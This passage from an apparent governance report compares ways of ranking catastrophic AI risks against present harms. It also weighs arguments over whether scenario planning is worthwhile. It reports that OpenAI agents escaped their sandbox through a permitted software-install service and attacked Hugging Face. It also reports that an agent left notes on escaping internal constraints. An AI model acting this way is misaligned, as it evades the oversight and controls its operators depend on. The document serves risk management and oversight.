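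Hugging Face's case is the most useful one for other companies' boards, because it suffered the consequences of a test it had no part in. A hospital or retailer could be in the same position even if it used no AI. Such companies should therefore include an attack by somebody else's agents in their risk registers. The entry doesn't need to specify whether a criminal sent the agents or a laboratory lost control of them.

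Directors of companies that do run agents could put these questions to their managers:

- **Which agents run with safeguards off, and what can they reach?** OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that it had allowed them to use for installing software.
- **Who can stop an agent while the facts are unclear?** OpenAI made a pause the default for its most serious alerts only after the attack.
- **Where does a report of odd behaviour go?** At OpenAI, an observation from May did not reach the people who needed it in July.
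- **Would we notice an intrusion ourselves?** Hugging Face did, and could not have relied on OpenAI to warn it.

Brown advises directors to keep records of why a system received its access. Those records would help with the first question, but they are of limited use here because nobody at OpenAI decided to give the agents access to Hugging Face. A board also needs to know what its agents could obtain beyond what the company granted them, which an access register wouldn't show. To find out, someone has to attack the sandbox, preferably before the next test begins.

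## How are catastrophic scenarios weighed against present harms?

A large AI company's risk register might include both a loss of control that will probably never happen and a biased product that is almost certainly harming people already. Managers have to decide which to work on first, and their decision can depend more on their method for ranking risks than on the facts.

A hypothetical company sells a hiring tool and also runs powerful AI agents. Over the next year, the hiring tool has a 90% chance of causing $20 million in harm by unfairly rejecting qualified applicants. The agents have a 0.1% chance of getting out of control and causing $100 billion in harm. The company could pay at most $5 billion of that before running out of money, and other people would bear the rest.

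### Two methods, three rankings

The more familiar method is the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. Staff rate each risk from 1 to 5 on both scales and multiply the ratings. Bengio and colleagues report that some AI developers include basic matrices in their safety frameworks.

The ratings depend on where the company sets the boundaries between levels. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) gives the likelihood bands from the UK's National Risk Register. The table combines these with the financial loss bands from the MIT expert survey.

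| Rating | Likelihood | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below $10,000 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 | Above 25% | $100 billion or more |

The hiring tool scores 5 × 3 = 15 and the loss-of-control scenario scores 1 × 5 = 5, so the company would deal with the hiring tool first.

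The other method is expected loss, the probability times the harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers use this form to state how much risk they will accept, for example as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of damage. The expected loss is $18 million for the hiring tool and $100 million for the loss of control, so the order reverses. But if the company counts only what it would have to pay, the expected loss from the loss of control falls to $5 million and the hiring tool comes first again.

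| Method | Hiring tool | Loss of control | Loss of control ranks first if its probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-by-five matrix | 15 | 5 | Above 5% (they tie from 1% to 5%) |
| Expected loss to society | $18 million | $100 million | Above 0.018% |
| Expected loss to the company | $18 million | $5 million | Above 0.36% |

These break-even points are far apart. If the probability of the catastrophe were just under 5%, the matrix would rate the two risks equally, even though society's expected loss from the catastrophe would be about $5 billion, nearly 280 times the figure for the hiring tool. Two managers who agree on every fact could therefore rank the risks differently if they think the probability is between 0.018% and 5%.

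### What goes wrong in a risk matrix

The catastrophe would do 5,000 times as much harm as the hiring tool and is 900 times less likely. Expected loss preserves both ratios, so the catastrophe's expected loss is 5.6 times as large. In the matrix, the 5,000-fold difference in harm only raises the harm rating from 3 to 5, while the 900-fold difference in probability lowers the probability rating from 5 to 1. The ratings stand for bands of very unequal width, but multiplying them treats every step as the same size.

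*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller risk. The paper found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is roughly the pattern when a company compares present harms with catastrophes.

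The error can also make the rarer event rank too high. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) compares a machine that spills one ounce of fuel five times an hour with one that spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the small spill would get a medium rating and the large one a high rating. But the small spills add up to more than 52 pounds a week, over five times as much fuel.

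In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a risk matrix on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires. Risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones. The researchers found a wrong ranking only after they added invented cases that followed the same pattern. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. That seems fair for infections with decades of records, and the case for caution is stronger for a catastrophe that has never happened.

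How risks rank can depend mainly on where the bands are set. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a matrix for AI risks in which the top severity level might start at a single death or $10 million in damage. On that scale, the hiring tool and the $100 billion catastrophe get the same severity rating, so only likelihood can separate them. The top likelihood level starts above 90%, so the catastrophe could outrank the hiring tool only if it were nearly certain. Even small changes in the cut-offs can reorder risks, according to a critique reported in Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*.

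A company can partly fix its matrix by using labels that grow as fast as the likelihood and severity they represent. With the bands above, the likelihood labels could be 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, and each severity label could be 100 times the last. The hiring tool would then score 6.25 million and the catastrophe 100 million, which exaggerates the difference but gets the order right. In two online experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland and colleagues found that labels of this kind helped people compare risks, but that a matrix was not always better than a short paragraph of text.

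Koessler and Schuett warn that the more finely staff divide a risk, the lower each part will rank. Better labels don't solve this problem, which also affects rankings by expected loss. Suppose a workshop splits loss of control into ten threat models, each with a 0.01% chance and an expected social loss of about $10 million. All ten rank below the hiring tool, although their combined expected loss is more than five times as large. The workshop could therefore push the catastrophe off the top of the list just by describing it in detail. To prevent this, staff should combine related threat models before comparing them with other risks.

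Despite these problems, Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended in 2023 that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence use risk matrices, partly because matrices let them consider catastrophic risks alongside other risks. That is better than leaving catastrophes out, but a company that already has a probability and a dollar figure, as in this example, has little reason to replace them with scores from 1 to 5.

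### Who bears the loss?

The difference between $100 million and $5 million in the example comes entirely from bankruptcy. The company can't lose more than it owns, so a $100 billion disaster costs it no more than a $5 billion one.

The example also slightly understates the relative importance of the catastrophe, because it assumes that the company pays for all the harm from its hiring tool. Many rejected applicants would never find out why they were rejected, and few would sue. If the company expected to pay for less than about 28% of that harm, loss of control would rank first even when counting only the company's own losses. Company losses are a poor guide to either risk, so a workshop should record harm to other people separately.

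Even a correct ranking of risks doesn't show where to spend money. Suppose the company has $1 million for safety. It could fix the hiring tool, which would cut the chance of harm from 90% to 10% and save society an expected $16 million. Or it could improve the monitoring of its agents, which would cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.09% and save an expected $10 million. Fixing the hiring tool is the better use of the money, even though the tool is the smaller risk.

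For society, the monitoring would also be well worth its cost. But it would save the company only $500,000 in expected losses, so managers who cared only about the company's money would fix only the hiring tool. A more accurate risk matrix would not change that decision, though regulation or liability insurance might.

Some people will reject expected loss for catastrophes. It treats a 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion as being as bad as a certain loss of $100 million, although a society can recover from the second much more easily. It also needs a price for everything, and no price for human extinction would satisfy everyone. For harms that are hard to price, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests instead describing the scenario in words and setting a maximum probability for it, though this still requires a probability.

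### Where does the probability come from?

The 0.1% in the example is invented. Jackson and colleagues point out that without good methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic scenarios, companies can't easily use them to set priorities. Tests of a model's abilities don't solve this problem by themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) notes that developers often don't state how a test result translates into severity or likelihood.

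When records are scarce, risk managers commonly ask experts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) accepts that this may be necessary for advanced AI but says researchers have not explored the limits of this approach enough.

The largest exercise for comparing AI risks is MIT's *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

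On average, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations added no further AI-specific safeguards, compared with 12.8% for false information. The two risks looked almost equal in the earlier table because it combined severe and catastrophic harm.

When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misalignment fell by 8 percentage points to 9%. Their estimates were higher for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%), which are usually counted as present harms. No risk fell below 5%. These estimates therefore don't support a company sorting its risks into "catastrophic" and "ordinary".

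### Beliefs, not frequencies

The 21.5% figure is an average of opinions. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes over many five-year periods. The study describes its figures as summaries of expert belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies".

An average can also hide deep disagreement. If 78 of 100 experts said 5% and the other 22 said 80%, the average would be 21.5%, although nobody had given an answer close to it. This example is hypothetical, but the study's experts did differ sharply over the probability of catastrophe. The study's 95% confidence interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

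The estimates may be too high. The experts specialised in AI risk, and some had volunteered for the survey, so they may worry more than their colleagues. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate predictions. According to the study, its results are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms, which supports their general scale but still allows for a very large error.

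The word "catastrophic" adds another uncertainty because the survey's two thresholds, 1 million deaths and $100 billion, are not obviously equivalent. US government departments usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths worth over $10 trillion, or over 100 times the financial threshold. The survey counted harms at either threshold as catastrophic, so experts may have had events of very different severity in mind.

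The researchers originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it after people who tested the survey pointed out that some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year.

A company also can't use the 9% for misalignment directly in its own calculation, because the figure covers the whole world for five years. If ten developers contributed to that risk equally and independently, each would have about a 0.19% chance a year of causing the catastrophe. In the worked example, loss of control would then rank first for society and the hiring tool first for the company. If the experts' figure is ten times too high, each developer's chance is about 0.018%, and the two risks are almost exactly equal for society. This calculation is crude because misalignment is not the same as loss of control and some developers are surely more dangerous than others.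 But it suggests that a company in this position can't yet rely on expert opinion to rank the two risks.

### One scale for everything

Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also develops models, does try to compare very different risks directly. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the company gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64, whether it involves discrimination or weapons. The formula is:

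risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2. A higher detectability score means the hazard is harder to detect, and a higher predictability score means it is more random.

A sudden, permanent and undetectable loss of control with a very low probability would score 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. The hiring tool might score 4 × 1.5 × 2 = 12, if staff judged its harm to be intermittent, gradual and fairly hard to detect. If they called the harm permanent, because a rejected applicant permanently loses the chance at that job, the tool would score 20 and rank above the loss-of-control scenario.

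The formula has no term for the number of people harmed or the money lost. The score for a gradual loss of control, like the one in the coding-agent story, would drop from 16 to 10, although the loss might be just as hard to undo. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also criticises Nvidia for not explaining how it scores each part of the formula. Nvidia's example gives disinformation a score of 49, which no combination of the permitted values can produce (the nearest is 48).

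Simkin and colleagues don't put much weight on the exact number. They say its value lies in comparing risks across models, and Nvidia was not developing frontier models when it published the document. The attempt is still useful because outsiders can see and dispute the judgements.

### Separate tracks

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid most of these comparisons by managing catastrophic risks under separate policies. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The table applies these criteria to the invented company.

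| Criterion | Biased hiring tool | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path to severe harm | No, the harm is too small | Yes |
| **Measurable:** tests can track the potential for that harm | Bias is measurable | Only partly |
| **Severe:** thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | Borderline at $100 billion |
| **Net new:** it was not possible with the tools of 2021 | No, biased hiring software already existed | Yes |
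| **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Mostly no | Depends on the scenario |

The hiring tool clearly fails, so nobody has to weigh it against a catastrophe. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Otherwise, a long list of frequent problems could keep rare events low in the matrix's ranking indefinitely.

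The criteria also exclude some catastrophic risks. OpenAI put several model abilities that matter for loss of control, including self-replication and undermining safeguards, into a second group for further research. One reason it gives is that some abilities need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. That is sensible for setting a testable threshold, but a risk isn't smaller because it is hard to measure. OpenAI's newer governance framework does include loss of control.

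Risks can also move between tracks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The EU code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, which returns a similar danger to the catastrophic track for companies that sign the code.

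Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers only catastrophic risks. The company addresses other concerns through its usage policy, which sets rules for customers, and its research on AI's effects on society. It says it wants to keep the scaling policy focused on the risks it prioritises most.

Separate tracks for catastrophic risks and present harms make sense because the work is different. Testing a hiring tool for bias requires data about applicants and knowledge of employment law, which are of little use for stopping an agent that is copying itself. But both tracks need staff, computing power and the attention of the same executives. The company still has to divide these resources, and separate policies make it easier to do so without explaining why. A harm that is ordinary today but could become catastrophic, such as false information, may also end up on the track with weaker requirements.

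### How narrow is OpenAI's framework?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, compared the framework with the 24 risks in the MIT catalogue. They distinguished between actions that the framework demands, requests, encourages or merely allows. They found that it doesn't demand evaluation of any of the risks. It requests some evaluation for three and some research for another three, and merely allows OpenAI to evaluate the other 18, which include discrimination, loss of privacy and false information.

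The count is accurate, but a policy about severe harm has no need to cover all 24 risks. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, unfairness and false statements, among other problems, outside the framework. Part of their reason for finding that the document requires nothing is that it is only a PDF file, which would be true of any written policy. The comparison is also not entirely independent of the MIT work, since Alexander Saeri also led the expert survey.

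Their criticism of the selection criteria is stronger, because a harm can be severe without being new, sudden or easy to measure. They also point out that the framework has no specific safeguard guidelines for the risks it leaves out. If a model scored badly on a bias test, the framework wouldn't specify what had to happen before release.

### Who gets the staff and the money?

Companies' published research is one indirect indication of their priorities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Companies increasingly concentrated on testing and alignment before release, while their attention to bias declined. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes areas of use such as medicine, finance, misinformation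 and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers.

This doesn't show that catastrophic risk took the place of present harms. Much alignment research is about making models follow instructions, which also makes them better products. Strauss and colleagues mainly blame commercial incentives, because a company has little to gain from publishing evidence that a product it already sells hurts people. Companies may also work on bias without publishing the results. The data end well before the incidents of 2026.

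A count of papers doesn't measure the staff or money a company assigns to each kind of risk. OpenAI's framework makes the chief executive or a designee responsible for resources, but Coggins and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee any particular level of them. OpenAI has estimated how much computing power its expanded monitoring requires, but without a comparable figure for its work on bias or false information, outsiders can't tell how it divides its effort.

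The rules for release are better documented. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards against severe harm before a model at the High level is released, but sets no such condition for bias. OpenAI might still refuse to release a badly biased model, but it would do so under other policies or on executives' judgement.

The industry has not agreed on how to weigh catastrophic scenarios against present harms. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit among the questions the Forum's members are still working on, and says that answering them requires public discussion. Companies could inform that discussion by publishing how many staff work on each kind of risk and how often each kind delayed a release in the past year.

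## Should companies spend time on such scenarios?

Most arguments about catastrophic AI scenarios concern news coverage, elections and laws. Whether a company should put loss of control on the agenda of a two-hour workshop is a smaller question. Some of the arguments are stronger in that setting, and others barely apply.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. On this view, people who dismiss a possible catastrophe need to be nearly certain, whereas those who raise it need only a credible case.

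Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

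Price suggests commercial aviation's accident rate, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. No developer could show today that it meets this limit.

One objection is that anybody could demand attention by inventing a terrible enough story. Price answers that leading scientists take the danger from AI seriously and that their estimates of its probability are far from tiny. This is a fair answer if those estimates are at least somewhat reliable. The principle gives a company a good reason to put loss of control on its list, but it doesn't determine how much time the risk deserves. Twenty minutes of discussion might be enough to satisfy the principle.

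### What developers know

Developers can see things that outsiders can't. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. Only someone with access to OpenAI's systems could have found the notes.

The science writer Philip Ball doubts that such access makes people good judges of the danger. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators.

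Both claims can be true, because finding a note in a log is different from forecasting extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger knows far more than outsiders about how Anthropic's models behave in tests, but no test measures how often extinction happens. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not quantify the worst-case risk at a New York City hearing in October.

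A workshop should therefore rely on staff for what they can observe, such as how long it takes to stop an agent, and give much less weight to their guesses about the end of humanity.

### Preparing before the event

Some measures work only if a company takes them in advance. Stix and colleagues make this argument about loss of control and want governments and companies to prepare for it now. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which is critical of such thinking, quotes the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse as writing that "some solutions need to be started well in advance".

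A common reply is that people would notice the danger and intervene. In 2016, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They agree that people can still choose what to build, but doubt anyone could reliably switch off a system much more intelligent than its operators, because it could anticipate their actions or manipulate them.

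For a company, the reply fails even without superintelligence. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but for several days didn't know they needed to. An opportunity to intervene is useful only if someone is watching for it and has the authority to act, and much of the purpose of a workshop is to arrange both.

The argument for spending time on these scenarios is weaker when they involve systems unlike any that exist. A company can plan in some detail how to cut off its current coding agent, but a detailed plan for an AI far more capable than people would be mostly guesswork.

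### Controls that reduce present harms too

Many measures that come out of a loss-of-control workshop have other uses. Logs that help engineers reconstruct what a runaway agent did can also help a company find out why its hiring tool rejected someone. Clear authority to stop a system is useful whether the system is attacking a server or giving customers false information about refunds. Partly for this reason, Price recommends dealing with short-term and long-term risks together.

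Measures against present harms and measures against loss of control overlap only partly. A test for whether a hiring tool treats men and women equally won't show whether an agent can evade its monitors, and keeping the agent off the internet won't help applicants who were unfairly rejected. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic material from training data, which could be a priority for present harms but might have no effect on some existential risks.

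A sceptic can also argue that if the controls are worth having anyway, the company could install them without working through a catastrophic scenario. Swoboda and colleagues examine a broader version of this objection, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. On this view, AI becomes dangerous through familiar failings such as carelessness and complacency, which people already have reason to correct, so AI takeover scenarios need few resources. They reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

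The coding-agent story supports this reply. A team worried about ordinary bugs would check whether somebody reviews each change. It might never ask whether the company could undo three months of changes, because it wouldn't need to know that to deal with any single bug.

There is also some experimental evidence that stories help people think of more kinds of harm. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared a control group with a group that only read stories and a group that also discussed them. The researchers sorted participants' answers into 17 types of harm, and 79% of the control group's answers fell into three of them: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy.

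The study measured the variety of answers with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types of harm. Entropy was 2.3 for the control group, 2.9 for the readers and 3.7 for the group that discussed the stories, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types. Political harms and violence assisted by technology came up only in the discussion group.

That large difference suggests that people identify more harms when they discuss a story than when they only read it. But a longer list isn't necessarily better, and a company would still have to work out which of the extra harms deserved attention. Healthcare tools are also very different from runaway agents.

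### Are the scenarios too speculative?

Critics say that much of the writing on AI catastrophe has little evidence behind it. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) describes how Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found a fragmented debate with bold and often unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a related criticism in *WIRED* in November. According to the institute's *Press Archives*, she distinguishes real concerns about AI safety from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and points to the rigorous standards and methods that already exist in risk assessment.

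Whether such scenarios are worth the time depends partly on how the workshop is run. The hazard analysis described earlier comes from established safety engineering, and staff can use it without believing that AI could cause human extinction. They can investigate a scenario if they can name the system, its access and the safeguard that would fail, but "a superintelligence takes over" is too vague to investigate.

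Following that rule strictly could exclude the worst dangers, because they may also be the hardest to specify. A retailer can reasonably leave the vaguer dangers alone, but a frontier developer should have researchers who study them between workshops and bring one back for discussion when they find a mechanism for it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI poses risks but argue that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence could make things much worse. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, by which they mean spreading defences across society instead of relying on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands.

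In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan called for stronger justification when a government restricts something before harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Writing in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they added that restrictions on AI models would be very hard to enforce because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.

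Kapoor and Narayanan's objection mostly doesn't apply to a company's own precautions. A developer that narrows its agent's permissions is acting before any harm occurs, but it is restricting its own system and isn't bypassing a democratic process. Backups and a way to do the work by hand would also make the company more resilient, which is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan want for society.

They wrote that essay two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Afterwards, Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that "this is no longer an academic topic". He is clearly right about agents breaking into other companies. The attack is much weaker evidence for extinction scenarios, which involve many further steps.

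### Does worrying about extinction make people worry less about bias?

The best-known objection is that talk of catastrophe distracts from people AI is already harming. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out harms from data centres and AI weapons. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with tobacco executives, who asked for more research to cast doubt on a harm their product was already causing. In this account, AI executives draw attention to a future harm that makes current ones look small.

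Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 participants in the US, Study 2 had 1,500 each in the US and the UK, and Study 3 had 4,800 in the US. Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, some saw five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, some saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in wording wouldn't affect the results.

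Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating, in points on each scale. Results in bold remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and a dash means they report no result.

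| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
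| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. In Study 3, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is larger than any of the increases. Its P value after the correction was 0.051, too close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 to dismiss. But Study 3, which was larger, found a small rise that could easily be chance. On balance, the experiments are good evidence against a strong effect on individual opinion, though a small effect remains possible.

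Narayanan had once made the distraction argument himself, but when the paper came out he publicly acknowledged that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, and he didn't think the argument had held up for public policy either.

### Why a meeting is different

A person can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less angry about a biased hiring tool, but a meeting that spends an hour on extinction has an hour less for the hiring tool. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

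Suppose a company normally spends a two-hour workshop on six present harms, at 20 minutes each. If it gives 40 of those minutes to loss of control, each harm gets about 13 minutes. Participants could be just as worried about discrimination as before and still spend a third less time on it.

Whether that does any damage depends on how the 40 minutes would otherwise have been spent. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the general argument in two steps. First, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, shifts the focus of companies' public statements to the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. Second, if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

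They find little support for the first step. For example, ChatGPT's success seems a simpler explanation for the investment boom than fear of extinction. They also reject the second step as a general rule, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. However, they concede that some distraction and trade-offs are possible.

Their evidence comes from politics and public debate, not from inside companies. They cite laws against deepfakes, the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and continued funding for AI ethics groups. Steady or rising attention to present harms doesn't rule out distraction, because it might have risen faster otherwise. One example is also out of date: they mention that California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024, but the state adopted SB 53 the following year. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life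 Institute, a campaign group.

AlgorithmWatch's evidence on funding has a similar gap. It reports that the funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. If Open Philanthropy hadn't funded that research, its interest in catastrophic risks might have led it to spend the money on pandemics rather than on biased software.

For a scenario to reduce a company's action on a present harm, four things must be true:

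- The total is fixed, so nobody lengthens the meeting or raises the budget.
- The time or money comes out of work on present harms and not out of something less useful.
- The displaced work would have reduced those harms.
- The controls that come out of the scenario don't reduce the same harms by as much.

A company can use its own records to check whether work on loss of control distracts staff from current problems such as bias. If a team used to fix reported bias problems in 30 days but takes 45 after it also takes on loss of control, the company has reason to suspect distraction, whatever the public thinks. It could then hold a separate session on loss of control or add staff. If the time to fix a problem doesn't change, the objection about distraction is weak for that company.

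### Do the scenarios flatter the product?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and leading critic of the AI industry, argues that catastrophic warnings are a form of marketing. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says technology leaders avoid discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" and are instead "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". Serazio (2026) likewise argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning about extinction can advertise the technology's power.

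The timing of some warnings has encouraged this suspicion. Hubinger's estimate became public weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares, and Axios reports that many people saw it as either a communications disaster or calculated "fear marketing". After the Hugging Face attack, Heather Ceylan, who runs information security at the software company Box, wrote that "the PR spin is a little too clean". Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports her view that OpenAI got to show off a frightening capability while presenting itself as responsible.

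OpenAI's models hacked one of the company's partners, OpenAI took days to notice, and law enforcement got involved. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, calls it ridiculous to treat the attack itself as a marketing stunt. The columnist finds it more plausible that OpenAI benefited from how it described the failure, but doubts that the benefit outweighed the harm of appearing unable to control its models.

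A warning may be true even when a company benefits from it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, has put the chance of AI causing extinction at 10% to 20%. His estimate could be badly wrong, but wanting to sell Google's products wouldn't explain it.

The objection is weaker against a private workshop, which customers never see, than against interviews, prospectuses and published risk reports. But it suggests a useful check on the scenarios. Some scenarios flatter the company by describing a model too capable for anyone to have contained. If every scenario on the list does this, the participants have probably spent too little time on their own mistakes, such as having a monitor send its warning to an address that nobody reads at weekends.

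### Do they help large companies shape the rules?

Gebru also told Democracy Now! that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. She said AI leaders lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, instead accuses companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

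The two complaints need different evidence because one is about too little regulation and the other is about regulation aimed at the wrong companies. Ahmed's version is weakened by the California and New York laws, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lobbying over open models supports it. Platformer reports that Anthropic has lobbied for restrictions on these models, which compete with its own, and that OpenAI has reportedly sought restrictions on Chinese ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies seeking a ban on open-weight models as a category.

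On Gebru's version, Kayser-Bril points out that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's language about extinction in September 2023, praised voluntary rules moments later, and has since pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. This sequence suggests a link, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused that push. Existing laws also remain relevant, since California is suing OpenAI under two of them.

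Swoboda and colleagues argue that warnings of catastrophe strengthen the case for regulation, so it would be strange for a company to use them to avoid regulation. That seems right for regulation in general, but a company may welcome rules that it helps to write.

The danger inside a company is that scenario planning turns into preparation for lobbying. Critics have a real example in the "day after" planning that Axios reported, which was mainly about educating Congress. A company could reduce the problem by having engineers and operations staff run its workshops and leaving out the government affairs team. It could also look at what each session produced. A session on loss of control that led to a policy paper but no change to any system would fit the critics' description.

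### How do people in the industry react?

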